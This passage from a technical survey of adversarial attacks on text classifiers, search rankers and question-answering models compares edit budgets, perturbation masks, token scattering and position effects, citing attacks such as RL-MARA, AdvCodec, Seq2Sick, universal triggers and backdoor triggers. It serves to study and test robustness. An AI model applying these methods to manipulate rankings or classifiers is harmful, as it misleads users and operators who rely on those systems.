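where naturalness is the sum of two ratings from ChatGPT, one for fluency and one for similarity to the original.

Dividing the relevance gain by the number of terms used stops the attack from favouring sentences just because they are long, but it may overcorrect. Suppose ten single-word edits each raise the relevance score by 0.02, and one ten-word sentence raises it by 0.2. Both options use ten terms and gain 0.2 in total. The first part of the formula gives the word edits a combined reward of 0.2 and the sentence only 0.02, before any discount for later steps. The sentence's length therefore counts against it twice, in the budget and in the reward. The naturalness reward also favours small edits, because the attack receives it at every step and small edits allow more steps.

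The following results are for documents that started in the last five of 100 places. The target, RankLLM, is a ranker trained to imitate ChatGPT's rankings, and was the hardest of the three targets to fool. IDEM is another attack that adds a sentence. All attacks were limited to 25 terms.

| Attack | Edits | Average places gained | Reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Words | 50.2 | 6.7% |
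| PLAT | Phrases | 45.9 | 5.9% |
| PAT | Sentence | 54.3 | 14.9% |
| IDEM | Added sentence | 63.2 | 21.8% |
| RL-MARA, single | The most promising level for each document | 62.6 | 21.2% |
| RL-MARA, triple | At least one edit at each level | 71.8 | 27.0% |
| RL-MARA, greedy | The most promising positions at any level | 74.8 | 28.9% |
| RL-MARA, full | Learned choice at any level | 85.0 | 34.3% |

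Choosing the best positions at any level, instead of using one level per document, raised the top-ten rate by 7.7 percentage points, and learning which edits to add raised it by another 5.4. Mixing levels therefore seems to help even without the learned selection. But the single-level version may be weaker than it should be, because it ignores every position marked for another level and so could run out of edits before it has used all 25 terms. The paper gives the shared limit but not how much of it each attack used.

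The naturalness reward made the edits harder to notice. Five people judged 32 edited documents from each attack. They thought 87 percent of RL-MARA's documents were unedited, close to the 90 percent for the originals. Without the naturalness reward, the figure fell to 58 percent.

### Later attacks and what they spend

In *Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the same team had a language model rewrite the document over five rounds. Their attack, AttChain, keeps the budget of 25 words but divides it between rounds instead of levels. In each round, the model borrows phrases from a higher-ranked document, and the number of words it may change is

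words = 25 × (current rank − rank of the other document) ÷ starting rank.

A document that started at rank 100, is now at 60 and has a target of 20 gets ten words. With this rule, AttChain moved 39.1 percent of bottom-ranked documents into the top ten against a BERT ranker, compared with 32.5 percent when every round got the same number of words and 36.9 percent for RL-MARA. Against RankLLM, AttChain did slightly worse than RL-MARA, with 31.6 percent compared with 34.3 percent.

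The formula can allow more than 25 words in total. If the document starts at 100 and the target is 20, the formula allows 20 words. If the document reaches only 60 and the target is again 20, the formula allows ten more, for a total of 30. The language model also receives the limit as an instruction, which it may not follow exactly.

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, measured what several ranking attacks changed. They couldn't include RL-MARA because its code is not public and its paper doesn't give enough detail to reproduce it faithfully. Their own attack, CRAFT, trains a language model to write one sentence to insert. The table covers passages that started between ranks 51 and 100.

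| Attack | Edits | Edit distance in tokens | Reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Words | 13.1 | 1.2% |
| IDEM | Added sentence | 11.6 | 32.1% |
| CRAFT | Added sentence | 19.9 | 44.5% |
| AttChain | Rewriting throughout | 38.8 | 34.5% |

AttChain changed about 39 tokens, well above its nominal limit of 25 words. Tokens and words are different units, but the gap is large enough to make the nominal limit unreliable. IDEM did almost as well with less than a third as many changes, so an attack that can edit at every level doesn't necessarily use its budget better.

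*One Word is Enough* (2026) reports success rates around 50 percent when an attacker changes a document by a single word related to the query. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) instead proposes coordinating edits across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which makes separate limits for each level even harder to compare.

### Testing with a mixed budget

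A tester who allows several kinds of edit should set one limit on the word-level edit distance between the original and the final text. Under a limit of 20 edits, the paraphrase in the dog groomer's review would use six and leave 14 for other changes. The tester should also compare the final text with the original when applying the limits on meaning and fluency.

In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) apply this rule to a chain of three word-level attacks. The attacks share 1,000 queries, and if one fails, the next starts again from the original text. A result counts only if it changes at most 10 percent of the original words and its similarity to the original is at least 0.9. Against a version of the language model Qwen2.5 trained to classify film reviews, the chain succeeded on 42.0 percent of texts, compared with 37.5 percent for the best of the three attacks alone.

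The same design provides a baseline for mixed attacks. An attacker allowed to use both levels can still use only one, so a perfect search with a mixed budget would never do worse than a word-only or sentence-only search with the same limit. Beating either one alone is therefore weak evidence that mixing helps. A tester can run a word attack, then start again from the original with a sentence attack, and count a success if either works. If the mixed attack beats this combined result with the same edit limit and total number of queries, that is good evidence that combining levels within one text helps. Reporting how many edits each level used would also show whether the successful texts were mixed.

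## Controlling where edits fall with a perturbation mask

To find out whether scattering edits matters, a tester has to move the edits around while keeping their number fixed. AdvCodec's word-level attack can do this with a perturbation mask, which is a list with a one for each token that the attack may change and a zero for every other token. For the token at position i,

z′ᵢ = zᵢ + mᵢ · z*ᵢ,

where zᵢ is the token's embedding, z*ᵢ is the perturbation and mᵢ is the mask value. A one lets the whole perturbation through, and a zero leaves the embedding as it was. The number of ones is the largest number of tokens the attack may change.

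The sentence "We waited an hour for the bill." has eight tokens, counting the full stop. In this example, the mask allows edits only to "waited" and "bill". The embeddings are invented and have only two numbers each.

| Token | Old vector | Perturbation | Mask | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0 | (0.1, 0.2) |
| waited | (0.8, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 1 | (0.5, 0.7) |
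| an | (0.0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0 | (0.0, 0.1) |
| hour | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.6, 0.1) |
| for | (0.3, 0.0) | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0 | (0.3, 0.0) |
| the | (0.1, 0.0) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (0.1, 0.0) |
| bill | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.1, −0.1) | 1 | (0.3, 0.8) |
| . | (0.0, 0.0) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0 | (0.0, 0.0) |

The attack then has to turn the vectors back into words. AdvCodec uses its tree decoder for this, but a simpler method takes the nearest word in the vocabulary. If "queued" is at (0.5, 0.6) and "check" is at (0.4, 0.8), each is 0.1 away from one of the new vectors, and the sentence becomes "We queued an hour for the check." The largest perturbation in the table was for "hour", but it had no effect because the mask multiplied it by zero.

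### Several attacks from one formula

The formula can change tokens but can't add them. For a concat or scatter attack, the attacker therefore inserts tokens first, then sets the mask to allow changes only at those positions.

| Attack | Tokens inserted first | Positions with a one |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | None | Chosen words of the original |
| Concat | A whole sentence | Every token of the new sentence |
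| Scatter | Single tokens at separate positions | The inserted tokens |

In any of these attacks, the tester can also set zeros to protect names, numbers or the answer to a question.

Wang and colleagues' scatter attack inserted tokens at random positions, about 10 in each review and 30 in each question-answering passage. In a review praising a car dealership called Towbin, it added words such as "unreliable" and "disgusting", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. One insertion produced "tow hostile bin", because the model splits the name into two tokens. Both tokens were unchanged, so setting their mask values to zero would not have protected the name unless the tester also forbade insertions between them.

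### Keeping a chosen answer fixed

In AdvCodec's answer-targeted attack, the fake answer has to survive decoding. A pair of gates, g₁ and g₂, protects it at each position j in the answer:

yⱼ ← g₁ · yⱼ + g₂ · xⱼ,

where yⱼ is the decoded word and xⱼ is the word in the seed sentence. The answer-targeted attack sets g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 1, which restores the seed word. The position-targeted attack sets g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0, which keeps whatever the decoder produced. With the seed "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989", the answer gates held the name while the rest became "ends a program on 1988".

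The gates give a firmer guarantee about the final words than a mask does, because they act after decoding and a mask acts before it. However, they also weaken the attack, as the earlier exact-match scores showed.

Neither device stops the added sentence from contradicting the passage. Wang and colleagues therefore required the added sentence to share no words with the sentence containing the true answer. The test is crude, since two sentences can contradict each other without sharing words. One of their published examples also appears to break the rule, because both sentences contain "teachers".

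### Choosing positions by hand, at random or by importance

A handwritten mask, such as one that always places the edit at the first position, takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it can understate what an attacker could achieve elsewhere in the text. *One Word is Enough* measured this on search systems. The attack inserts the single word whose embedding is closest to the average embedding of the query's words, and it succeeds if the document moves up the ranking at all. Against a BERT ranker on a 2019 set of queries, inserting the word at the start of the document succeeded 57 percent of the time. Choosing a better position raised the rate to 91 percent.

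To choose the position, the attack scores each token by

I(tᵢ) = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖²,

where eᵢ is the token's embedding and L is a loss that grows when other documents outrank the target. It tries the new word at the 20 highest-scoring positions and keeps the best result. Some of the gain therefore comes from having 20 attempts instead of one, and a test with 20 random positions would have shown how much. Against another ranker, monoT5, choosing the position raised success by only 8 percentage points.

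Random masks provide a baseline for more careful methods. When Liang and colleagues gave PivotAttack randomly chosen words, its success rate fell by less than five percentage points. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which attacks detectors of machine-written text, choosing tokens at random instead of by importance lowered the success rate by 20.81 percentage points.

### Learning the mask through a penalty

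An attack can also begin with every position open and learn which ones to leave alone. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, did this for models that translate or summarise text. Their attack looks for a list of perturbations δ, one per word, that minimises

L(X + δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖₂ + λ₂ Σᵢ min_w ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖₂.

The first term is low when the attack succeeds. The second, called a group lasso, adds up how far each word moves. The third is the distance from each perturbed word to the nearest real word, w. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

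The group lasso favours changing a few words because it adds up the distances without squaring them. Suppose an attack can move either one word by 1 or two words by 0.5 each. A squared penalty would be 1 for the single move and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the pair, so it would favour spreading the change. The group lasso penalty is 1 in both cases. At each step, the attack also shortens every perturbation by a fixed amount and sets any perturbation shorter than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, a perturbation of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, and one of length 0.15 disappears. The positions that still have a perturbation are in effect the mask.

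However, a penalty doesn't set a firm limit on edits. On news texts averaging 30 words, Seq2Sick changed about two words to force one chosen keyword into the summary, five to force two and nine to force three. Its success rate fell from 99.8 percent with one keyword to 43.0 percent with three. A tester with a fixed limit would have to adjust λ₁ or reject texts with too many edits.

TextHoaxer, by Ye and colleagues, works without gradients from the target. It starts by swapping in random synonyms until the model gives the wrong label, then tries to bring the text closer to the original. It writes each word's perturbation as pᵢ = γᵢρᵢ, where γᵢ is the magnitude and ρᵢ the direction, and minimises

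−λ₁ sim(x, x′) + λ₂ Σᵢ ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σᵢ |γᵢ|,

subject to the label staying wrong. The first term rewards similarity to the original text, the second discourages large moves and the third is meant to reduce the number of changed words. If every direction has length one, the third term is the same as Seq2Sick's group lasso.

The published update rule doesn't set small magnitudes to exactly zero. With λ₃ = 0.1, the sparsity term shrinks magnitudes above 0.1 but not those below it. Other steps keep some of the original words. The attack maps each vector to the nearest word in a list that includes the original, so a small perturbation may change nothing. When it tests a new perturbation, it replaces words in order of how far their vectors moved, largest first, and stops once the model predicts the wrong label.

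*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler method that changes fewer words. It starts from the same kind of random replacement, then puts original words back one at a time as long as the label stays wrong, and also searches for closer synonyms. With BERT as the target, SSPAttack changed 5.3 percent of the words in Yelp reviews, while TextHoaxer changed 9.4 percent. On news items, the figures were 10.1 and 15.4 percent. Both attacks had the same success rate because the initial random replacement determines it. *Iron Sharpens Iron* also found that removing unnecessary edits improved text quality without reducing success.

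### Choosing positions and words together

Choosing positions first can waste the budget, because an influential word may have no useful substitute. In the soup review, deleting "ignored" lowered the classifier's confidence the most, but replacing "cold" did more damage than replacing "ignored".

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, choose both at once. Their mask z marks the positions to change, and ŝ contains the substitutes:

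x_adv = (1 − z) ∘ x + z ∘ ŝ, with Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ k.

The symbol ∘ means position-by-position multiplication, and k is the budget. Gradients don't work directly on choices between zero and one, so the attack temporarily allows values in between. It treats each value as the probability of opening that position, draws 20 random masks, averages their gradients and adjusts the probabilities. It selects substitutes the same way.

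Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with a greedy search that used the same list of substitutes. The table shows success rates against BERT on sentences from film reviews.

| Search | 5% of words | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 18.0% | 49.2% | 68.5% | 80.8% | 87.8% | 90.1% |
| TextGrad | 31.6% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% | 95.8% |

TextGrad's lead was largest with a 5 percent budget, where a wasted edit hurt the attack most. The result doesn't isolate the effect of choosing positions and words together, since TextGrad also uses gradients and random restarts.

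More recent attacks choose positions better but don't fully combine that choice with the choice of words. PivotAttack chooses a group of words to replace before it looks for substitutes, and it prefers the substitute that keeps the text most similar to the original over the one that does the most damage. *One Word is Enough* first chooses the word from the query and then chooses the position.

RL-MARA, the ranking attack that mixes word, phrase and sentence edits, comes closer to choosing edits jointly, because it learns which combination of proposed edits to apply. Bigdeli and colleagues object that it is complex, since it trains a substitute ranker and uses reinforcement learning. They also say that earlier ranking attacks had no way to optimise success and text quality together, although RL-MARA's reward includes both.

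The methods differ in what they need from the target model and how firmly they limit the edits.

| Method | Access | Main cost | Limit on changed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand or at random | None | None for choosing positions | Exact |
| Deleting each word in turn | Confidence scores | One query per word | Exact |
| *One Word is Enough*, best position | Gradients | One gradient calculation and 20 trial insertions | One word |
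| Seq2Sick | Gradients | A gradient calculation and a search for the nearest words at every step | Penalty only |
| TextHoaxer | Labels | A budget of 1,000 queries in the main tests | Penalty only |
| SSPAttack | Labels | At least one query per changed word in each round | No fixed limit |
| TextGrad | Gradients | 3.65 seconds per text, compared with 1.03 to 1.69 for three greedy attacks | k positions |

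### How a mask can fail

A mask limits which words change, but not how much they change. In one summarisation example, Seq2Sick changed a single word, turning "has ordered most units of his army" into "has jean-sebastien most units of his army". This edit would pass any limit on the number of changed words. Unusual wording sometimes raises perplexity. On one news dataset, average perplexity was 102 for the original texts, 160 after attacks that forced one keyword into the summary and 352 after attacks that forced two.

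Sentiment is a poor test of whether edits to news preserve meaning. Cheng and colleagues rely on it when they argue that their edits mostly preserved meaning because only 2.2 percent of 500 altered texts changed sentiment. Another attack replaced "north korea is entering" with "north detectives is apprehended", which destroys the sentence's meaning without making it clearly more positive or negative. A tester should compare each new word with the one it replaced and have people read the full text.

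The size of a perturbation can also be misleading. In the worked example, "bill" moved only 0.14, while "waited" moved 0.5. If "beak" had been at (0.3, 0.8), the smaller move would have changed "bill" to "beak". In a real case, AdvCodec kept 15 of the 18 words in a sentence from a positive review but changed "fantastic" to "violation". The tester should therefore measure the distance between the old and new words after decoding, rather than the length of the perturbation. Restricting substitutes to synonyms helps, but TextHoaxer still changed "explorers" to "colonist" in a news item.

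Words can change even where the mask has a zero. AdvCodec's decoder works down a grammatical tree, so one edit can affect the words below it. The decoder may also make mistakes, which a tester can check for by first running it with a mask of all zeros, where any difference from the original comes from the decoder. After the attack, a token-by-token comparison will show whether any protected words have changed. The tester can copy the originals back, as the answer gates do, but must then run the target model again because the correction may undo the attack.

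Randomly rounding a fractional mask to zeros and ones can exceed the edit budget. Suppose 20 positions each have a 0.1 probability of being opened to edits. The probabilities add up to a budget of two, but independent draws will open more than two positions about 32 percent of the time. The attacker can detect the excess by counting the ones in the final mask, then either reject the draw or keep only the two highest-ranked positions.

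Rounding vectors to words can also make an attack fail. When Cheng and colleagues optimised the vectors freely and chose the nearest words only at the end, none of the 100 attacked texts produced the target keywords, even though the method is meant to find vectors that do. Seq2Sick avoids this by returning to real words at every step. A tester should count a success only when the final text, after rounding, fools the model.

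## Whether scattering edits makes an attack harder

Scattering affects an attacker differently depending on whether it is optional or compulsory. A contiguous block is one of many ways to place a given number of tokens, so an attacker who can put them anywhere can still choose the block. Let S be the positions of the inserted tokens, w the tokens themselves and f(S, w) the score that the attacker wants to raise. For the same number of tokens,

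max f(S, w) over all placements ≥ max f(S, w) over contiguous placements.

An attacker who searches perfectly therefore can't do worse when allowed to scatter edits. This holds for any model, even under limits on meaning and fluency, if the same limits apply to every placement.

An attacker who has to scatter edits has no such assurance, because some tokens work only as a phrase. Adding "five stars" to the soup review might sway a classifier, but splitting the words up, as in "The soup was five cold and the waiter stars ignored us", probably wouldn't have the same effect. A test that forces the tokens apart or puts them at random positions excludes most phrases.

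Scattering can also hurt an attacker whose search is limited. A text of n words has n + 1 gaps, counting the ones before the first word and after the last. A block can go in any of these gaps, but k tokens that may be separated can go in

(n + k)! ÷ (n! k!)

different arrangements. For three tokens and the 21-word soup review, that is 22 blocks and 2,024 arrangements. For ten tokens and a 200-word review, it is 201 blocks and about 37 quadrillion arrangements, all of which a defender would have to cover to guarantee robustness. With 1,000 queries, an attacker could try a given block in every gap of the longer review and have almost 800 queries left for improving the words. The same queries would cover a negligible share of the scattered arrangements.

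Attackers can narrow this search by ranking the positions first. One version of the attack in *BAE* (2020) starts with the most influential word in the text, inserts a token to its left or right, then moves to the next most influential word. The single-word attack on search systems described earlier also did much better against a BERT ranker when it chose the position for each document. AdvCodec's scatter attack used random positions, so its results apply to an attacker who has to scatter edits and cannot choose where they go.

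### Concat and scatter attacks on reviews

Wang and colleagues ran both attacks on Yelp reviews with the same target ratings. The table shows targeted success rates. In the fourth row, they generated the text by attacking the self-attentive classifier and then tested it on BERT.

| Attack | Classifier | Concat | Scatter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCodec, white-box | BERT | 99.0% | 97.6% | −1.4 |
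| AdvCodec, white-box | Self-attentive | 95.6% | 86.9% | −8.7 |
| Seq2Sick, white-box | Self-attentive | 93.3% | 57.0% | −36.3 |
| AdvCodec, transferred | BERT | 49.9% | 29.8% | −20.1 |
| TextFooler, black-box | BERT | 4.2% | 10.7% | +6.5 |

The scatter attack did worse in four of the five comparisons. However, it added only 10 tokens on average, while the concat attack added 19, so any of those four results could be due to the smaller number of tokens, their placement or both.

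The concat attack always put its added sentence at the front of the review, while the scattered tokens fell throughout the text. If edits at the front are especially effective, the concat attack had a further advantage unrelated to keeping the tokens together.

In the first row, scattering achieved nearly the same success as the concat attack with about half the tokens, but this doesn't show that scattering is more efficient. With a success rate of 99 percent, we can't tell whether the extra tokens helped. The concat attack might also have succeeded on almost every review with ten tokens, or with far fewer, given how often changing a single word fools BERT.

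TextFooler was the exception, and its success rate more than doubled when the tokens were scattered. Since TextFooler can replace the inserted tokens only with near-synonyms, a long block may not help it much. Scattered tokens also interrupt the original sentences, which could cause a classifier to make errors even if the tokens are poorly chosen. Both of TextFooler's rates were low, though, and the experiment didn't test either explanation.

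These results appear in the original AdvCodec paper. The later version, T3, covers only added sentences and leaves the scatter results out.

### How much the number of tokens matters

Other experiments show that a difference of nine tokens can matter. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier that flags unfair clauses in online terms of service, using universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that an attacker can insert into any input. They varied the trigger's length (three, five or eight tokens) and position (the beginning, middle or end of the clause). The classifier correctly flagged about 80 percent of unfair clauses without a trigger, about 60 percent with a three-token trigger and as few as 13 percent with an eight-token trigger.

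*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), which introduced this kind of attack, also describes a trade-off in length: longer triggers are more effective but easier to notice. In search systems, *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) found that word-substitution attacks grew stronger as the number of substituted words rose from 10 to 30 to 50.

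The experiment by Xu, Broda and colleagues comes close to a fair comparison because it varies the number of trigger tokens and their position separately. But every trigger was a contiguous block, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of scattering the same tokens.

### Why targeted scatter failed on questions

Wang and colleagues also tried scattering tokens through SQuAD passages. The targeted attack, meant to make the model give a chosen fake answer, failed. The untargeted attack, with up to 30 inserted tokens, reduced BERT's exact-match score from 81.2 to 34.3, while AddSent reduced it to 46.8.

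The difference probably arises because these models answer a question by picking a start and an end position in the passage and returning everything between them. If "donald" is in the second sentence and "trump" is in the fifth, no choice of start and end gives "donald trump" alone. The model could return one of the words, or both with the long stretch of original text between them.

A one-word fake answer would avoid this problem, but scattering also removes the context that makes a fake answer convincing. The concat attack builds a whole statement that resembles the question, and it did far less damage when it started from a random sentence. A lone name in an unrelated sentence has little to connect it to the question. An untargeted attacker doesn't need that connection, because any wrong answer is enough.

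The comparison with AddSent is weak evidence about placement, because AddSent tries only a few grammatical sentences, whereas AdvCodec optimises its tokens against the model. AdvCodec's own added sentences are a better baseline. Wang and colleagues report that these added only about 12 tokens to the passages on average, yet the position-targeted version reduced BERT's exact match to 29.3. The scatter attack was allowed more than twice as many tokens and did slightly less damage, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain why scattering was weaker on questions. However, the added sentences had the advantage of starting from the question, so the difference may come from the choice of words as well as their placement.

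### Moving the same sentence to different places

To test the effect of position directly, Wang and colleagues took sentences they had written to attack one BERT model and inserted them at the front, middle or back of the text. They then tested the results on a second BERT with the same design but different parameters. Only the position changed, while the words and their number stayed the same. The table shows targeted success rates for reviews and exact-match scores for questions. A lower exact-match score means a stronger attack.

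| Test | Front | Middle | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, word-level attack (success) | 82.0% | 67.8% | 73.9% |
| Reviews, sentence-level attack (success) | 21.7% | 17.4% | 22.0% |
| Questions, word-level attack (exact match) | 31.9 | 39.1 | 32.3 |
| Questions, sentence-level attack (exact match) | 42.4 | 51.3 | 47.0 |

The middle was the weakest place in every row. The front was clearly the strongest in two rows and about equal to the back in the other two. Other studies of fixed positions also found an advantage at the front. Xu, Broda and colleagues found that triggers worked best at the beginning of a clause, and *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* reports that text inserted into documents ranked by a search system also worked best at the beginning.

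These results may explain part of the gap between the concat and scatter attacks. If the ends of a review are its first and last tenths, only about two of ten randomly placed tokens will fall there. A block at the front has all its tokens in what seems to be the most effective place, so it would do better than randomly scattered tokens even if keeping tokens together made no difference.

Adding a whole sentence in the middle has another disadvantage. Jia and Liang put AddSent's sentence at the end, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They avoided the middle because a new sentence there can break the link between a pronoun and what it refers to, which might change the correct answer. They avoided the beginning because readers expect a topic sentence there. The position that best fools a model may therefore be one where an added sentence is likely to make the text invalid.

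### Does attention explain the pattern?

Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT pays more attention to both ends of a text and tends to overlook the middle. They infer this from the success rates. The experiment neither measured nor changed the model's attention, so several other causes could explain the same pattern.

One is that an attack works best in the position the attacker optimised it for. Wang and colleagues wrote their review sentences for the front, which is where the word-level attack did best. This kind of effect can be strong in backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a model so that a trigger phrase produces a chosen output. In one test in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), a trigger that was always at the end of the training texts worked 99.2 percent of the time at the end, 67.9 percent at the start and 35.2 percent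 at random positions. A backdoor changes the model itself, so the comparison is only suggestive.

This cause can't explain the question-answering results. Wang and colleagues wrote those sentences for the end of the passage, but the sentence-level attack lowered exact match by 4.6 points more when they were placed at the start. Placement at the start therefore seems to help the attack in itself, at least in question answering.

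The BERT classifier also read only the first 512 tokens, so it may have missed some sentences at the back of very long reviews. This would lower the success rate there but wouldn't explain why the middle did worse.

The content of a text also tends to vary with position. *MGAL* (2026), a test of long-document reading in several languages, found that models did best in its word-level and paragraph-level tasks when the answer was near the start or end. When the task was to restore a missing sentence, most models did best if the sentence came from the middle. The paper attributes this to the text itself, in which opening and closing sentences are often easy to confuse with each other, while middle sentences contain specific facts that link them to their neighbours.

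The best recent evidence on attention comes from *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026). The study gave models ten documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and moved that document through all ten positions. It compared transformers, which use attention, with state-space models, which read the text in order and carry information forward in a running memory. The main comparison used models with just under three billion parameters. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was when that document was at the start or the end instead of in the middle.

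| Model | Start minus middle | End minus middle |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +5.2 | +7.5 |
| State-space, first version | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| State-space, second version | −1.8 | +10.5 |

The state-space models had about as large an end advantage as the transformer, so a model can have an end advantage without attention. Only the transformer had a start advantage, which fits the idea that attention causes it. But these models also differed in depth and in how they represent position. When Behera and colleagues compared two more closely matched models, adding some attention layers increased the start advantage by 1.9 points, a result compatible with no effect (95 percent confidence interval −0.6 to 4.4).

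They also found that transformers that concentrated more attention on the first tokens tended to have a larger start advantage. This is a correlation across models of different sizes, and they did not complete an experiment that blocked this attention. Changing only the prompt template cut one transformer's start advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5. Attention may well contribute to position effects, but a tester can't assume that every transformer is most vulnerable at the start.

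### Position effects in current models

Most recent research on position is about where a model can find useful information, rather than where an attacker should put misleading text. The two are related because a model that processes one part of its input poorly may also be less affected by adversarial text there. However, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research in which position effects became marginal in practical retrieval, where distracting passages can also appear at the edges of the input. It also notes that the effects vary with the model, the task and the length of the input.

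The effects of position are small in the strongest models tested. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and placed that document at five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, but only 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Earlier experiments with GPT-3.5 had found drops of more than 20 points. Most models still did better with the document at the beginning or the end than in the middle.

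Even these small gaps may be overstated. Each result is based on 500 questions, and chance alone would make the highest and lowest of five scores differ. The gaps were larger in some other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

DeepSeek's models were less sensitive to position when they reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in its reasoning mode than in its ordinary mode. In 38 percent of them, the ordinary mode failed to resolve a conflict between documents. An adversarial sentence often creates this kind of conflict, so reasoning might make its position matter less. But the irrelevant documents in the experiment were chosen at random, not written to mislead the model.

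Position effects also depend on how much of the model's context window the input fills. The context window is the most text a model can process at once. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They found that text at the beginning and end of the input had an advantage as long as the input filled no more than half the window. With longer inputs, the advantage of the beginning faded and the advantage of the end stayed about the same. A 200-word review fills about 0.2 percent of a 128,000-token window, so this shift matters only for attacks on very long inputs.

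These findings give little reason to expect that moving one block within a short document would greatly change its effect on a current model, and they provide even less evidence about splitting the block. For attacks on chat models, *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that the end of a prompt is not always the most sensitive place and that spreading out a fixed number of tokens can help the attacker.

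### Longer documents

A longer document gives the attacker more places for edits, but the effect on success depends on whether the budget grows with length. A percentage limit allows more edits in a longer document. A fixed limit of ten insertions allows one every 20 words in a 200-word text, but only one every 100 words in a 1,000-word text.

Evidence on whether longer texts are easier to attack is mixed. *TextBugger* (2018) attacked three commercial text-analysis services with documents of up to 200 words and found that length had little effect on the success rate. *DiffuseDef* (2024) tested defended classifiers on film reviews and found that TextFooler usually succeeded more often on longer ones. Two of the defended models resisted almost no attacks on reviews of more than 300 tokens, though one defence worked better on longer reviews. TextFooler can keep changing words until it succeeds,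 so it may do better on long reviews because it makes more edits rather than because it has more places to put them.

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why longer texts may need more insertions. In its model of a two-label task, some words are informative and others are only accidentally associated with a label. The attacker adds accidentally associated words until they outweigh the informative ones. With high probability, the number needed is at most

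r L η ÷ (σ(p) Φ⁻¹(ρ^(1/V))), rounded up.

Here L is the length of the text, r is the largest share of its tokens that are informative, and η is the strength of their signal. V is the number of uninformative tokens in the vocabulary, and p is the highest probability that any of them occurs. This probability determines σ(p), the typical size of the accidental associations. ρ is the probability that the bound fails, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

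All else equal, doubling the document length doubles the bound, while a larger vocabulary lowers it because the attacker has more accidental associations to exploit. The formula has no term for position, so scattered and contiguous insertions are equally effective in this model. Real language models respond to word order, but the effect of length is still a reason to compare placements in documents of the same length.

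In a small test with 40 questions, *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that changing the relevant passage's position among 20 documents affected one model more than changing the number of documents did.

### A test that separates number from placement

AdvCodec lacks a comparison of all four conditions: 10 contiguous tokens, 10 scattered tokens, 19 contiguous tokens and 19 scattered tokens.

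1. **Use the same documents in every condition.** Choose reviews that the model classifies correctly and that will still fit within its input limit after the attacker adds 19 tokens.
2. **Draw several random placements for each review.** For the scattered conditions, draw five sets of 19 gaps and use ten gaps from each set for the smaller budget. For the contiguous conditions, draw five gaps and put the whole block in each one. Blocks and scattered tokens are then equally likely to fall in any part of the review.
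3. **Give every attack the same resources.** Use the same search method, starting tokens, vocabulary and number of queries or optimisation steps, with a mask that lets the attack change only the inserted tokens. A grammar requirement for the blocks alone would make the comparison unfair.
4. **Average the success rate over the five placements.** Counting a review as a success if any placement works would measure something else. If each placement had an independent 50 percent chance of success, at least one of five would work 97 percent of the time.

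The next table gives two sets of invented results for this test.

| Invented results | 10 contiguous | 10 scattered | 19 contiguous | 19 scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 60% | 54% | 80% | 70% |
| Case B | 46% | 54% | 80% | 88% |

A study that compared only 19 contiguous tokens with 10 scattered ones would find 80 and 54 percent in both cases and might conclude that scattering makes the attack weaker. The full table shows that this is true in case A and false in case B. Let C₁₀, S₁₀, C₁₉ and S₁₉ be the four success rates, with C for contiguous and S for scattered. The average effects are

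effect of number = [(C₁₉ − C₁₀) + (S₁₉ − S₁₀)] ÷ 2,

effect of placement = [(S₁₀ − C₁₀) + (S₁₉ − C₁₉)] ÷ 2.

In case A, the nine extra tokens add 18 points on average and scattering subtracts 8, which together account for the 26-point gap. In case B, the extra tokens add 34 points and scattering adds 8, so the larger number of tokens hides the benefit of scattering.

The effect of placement may depend on the number of tokens. In case A, the attack does 6 points worse when 10 tokens are scattered and 10 points worse when 19 are. A tester should report both figures as well as the average, because a larger budget might widen this gap or reverse it.

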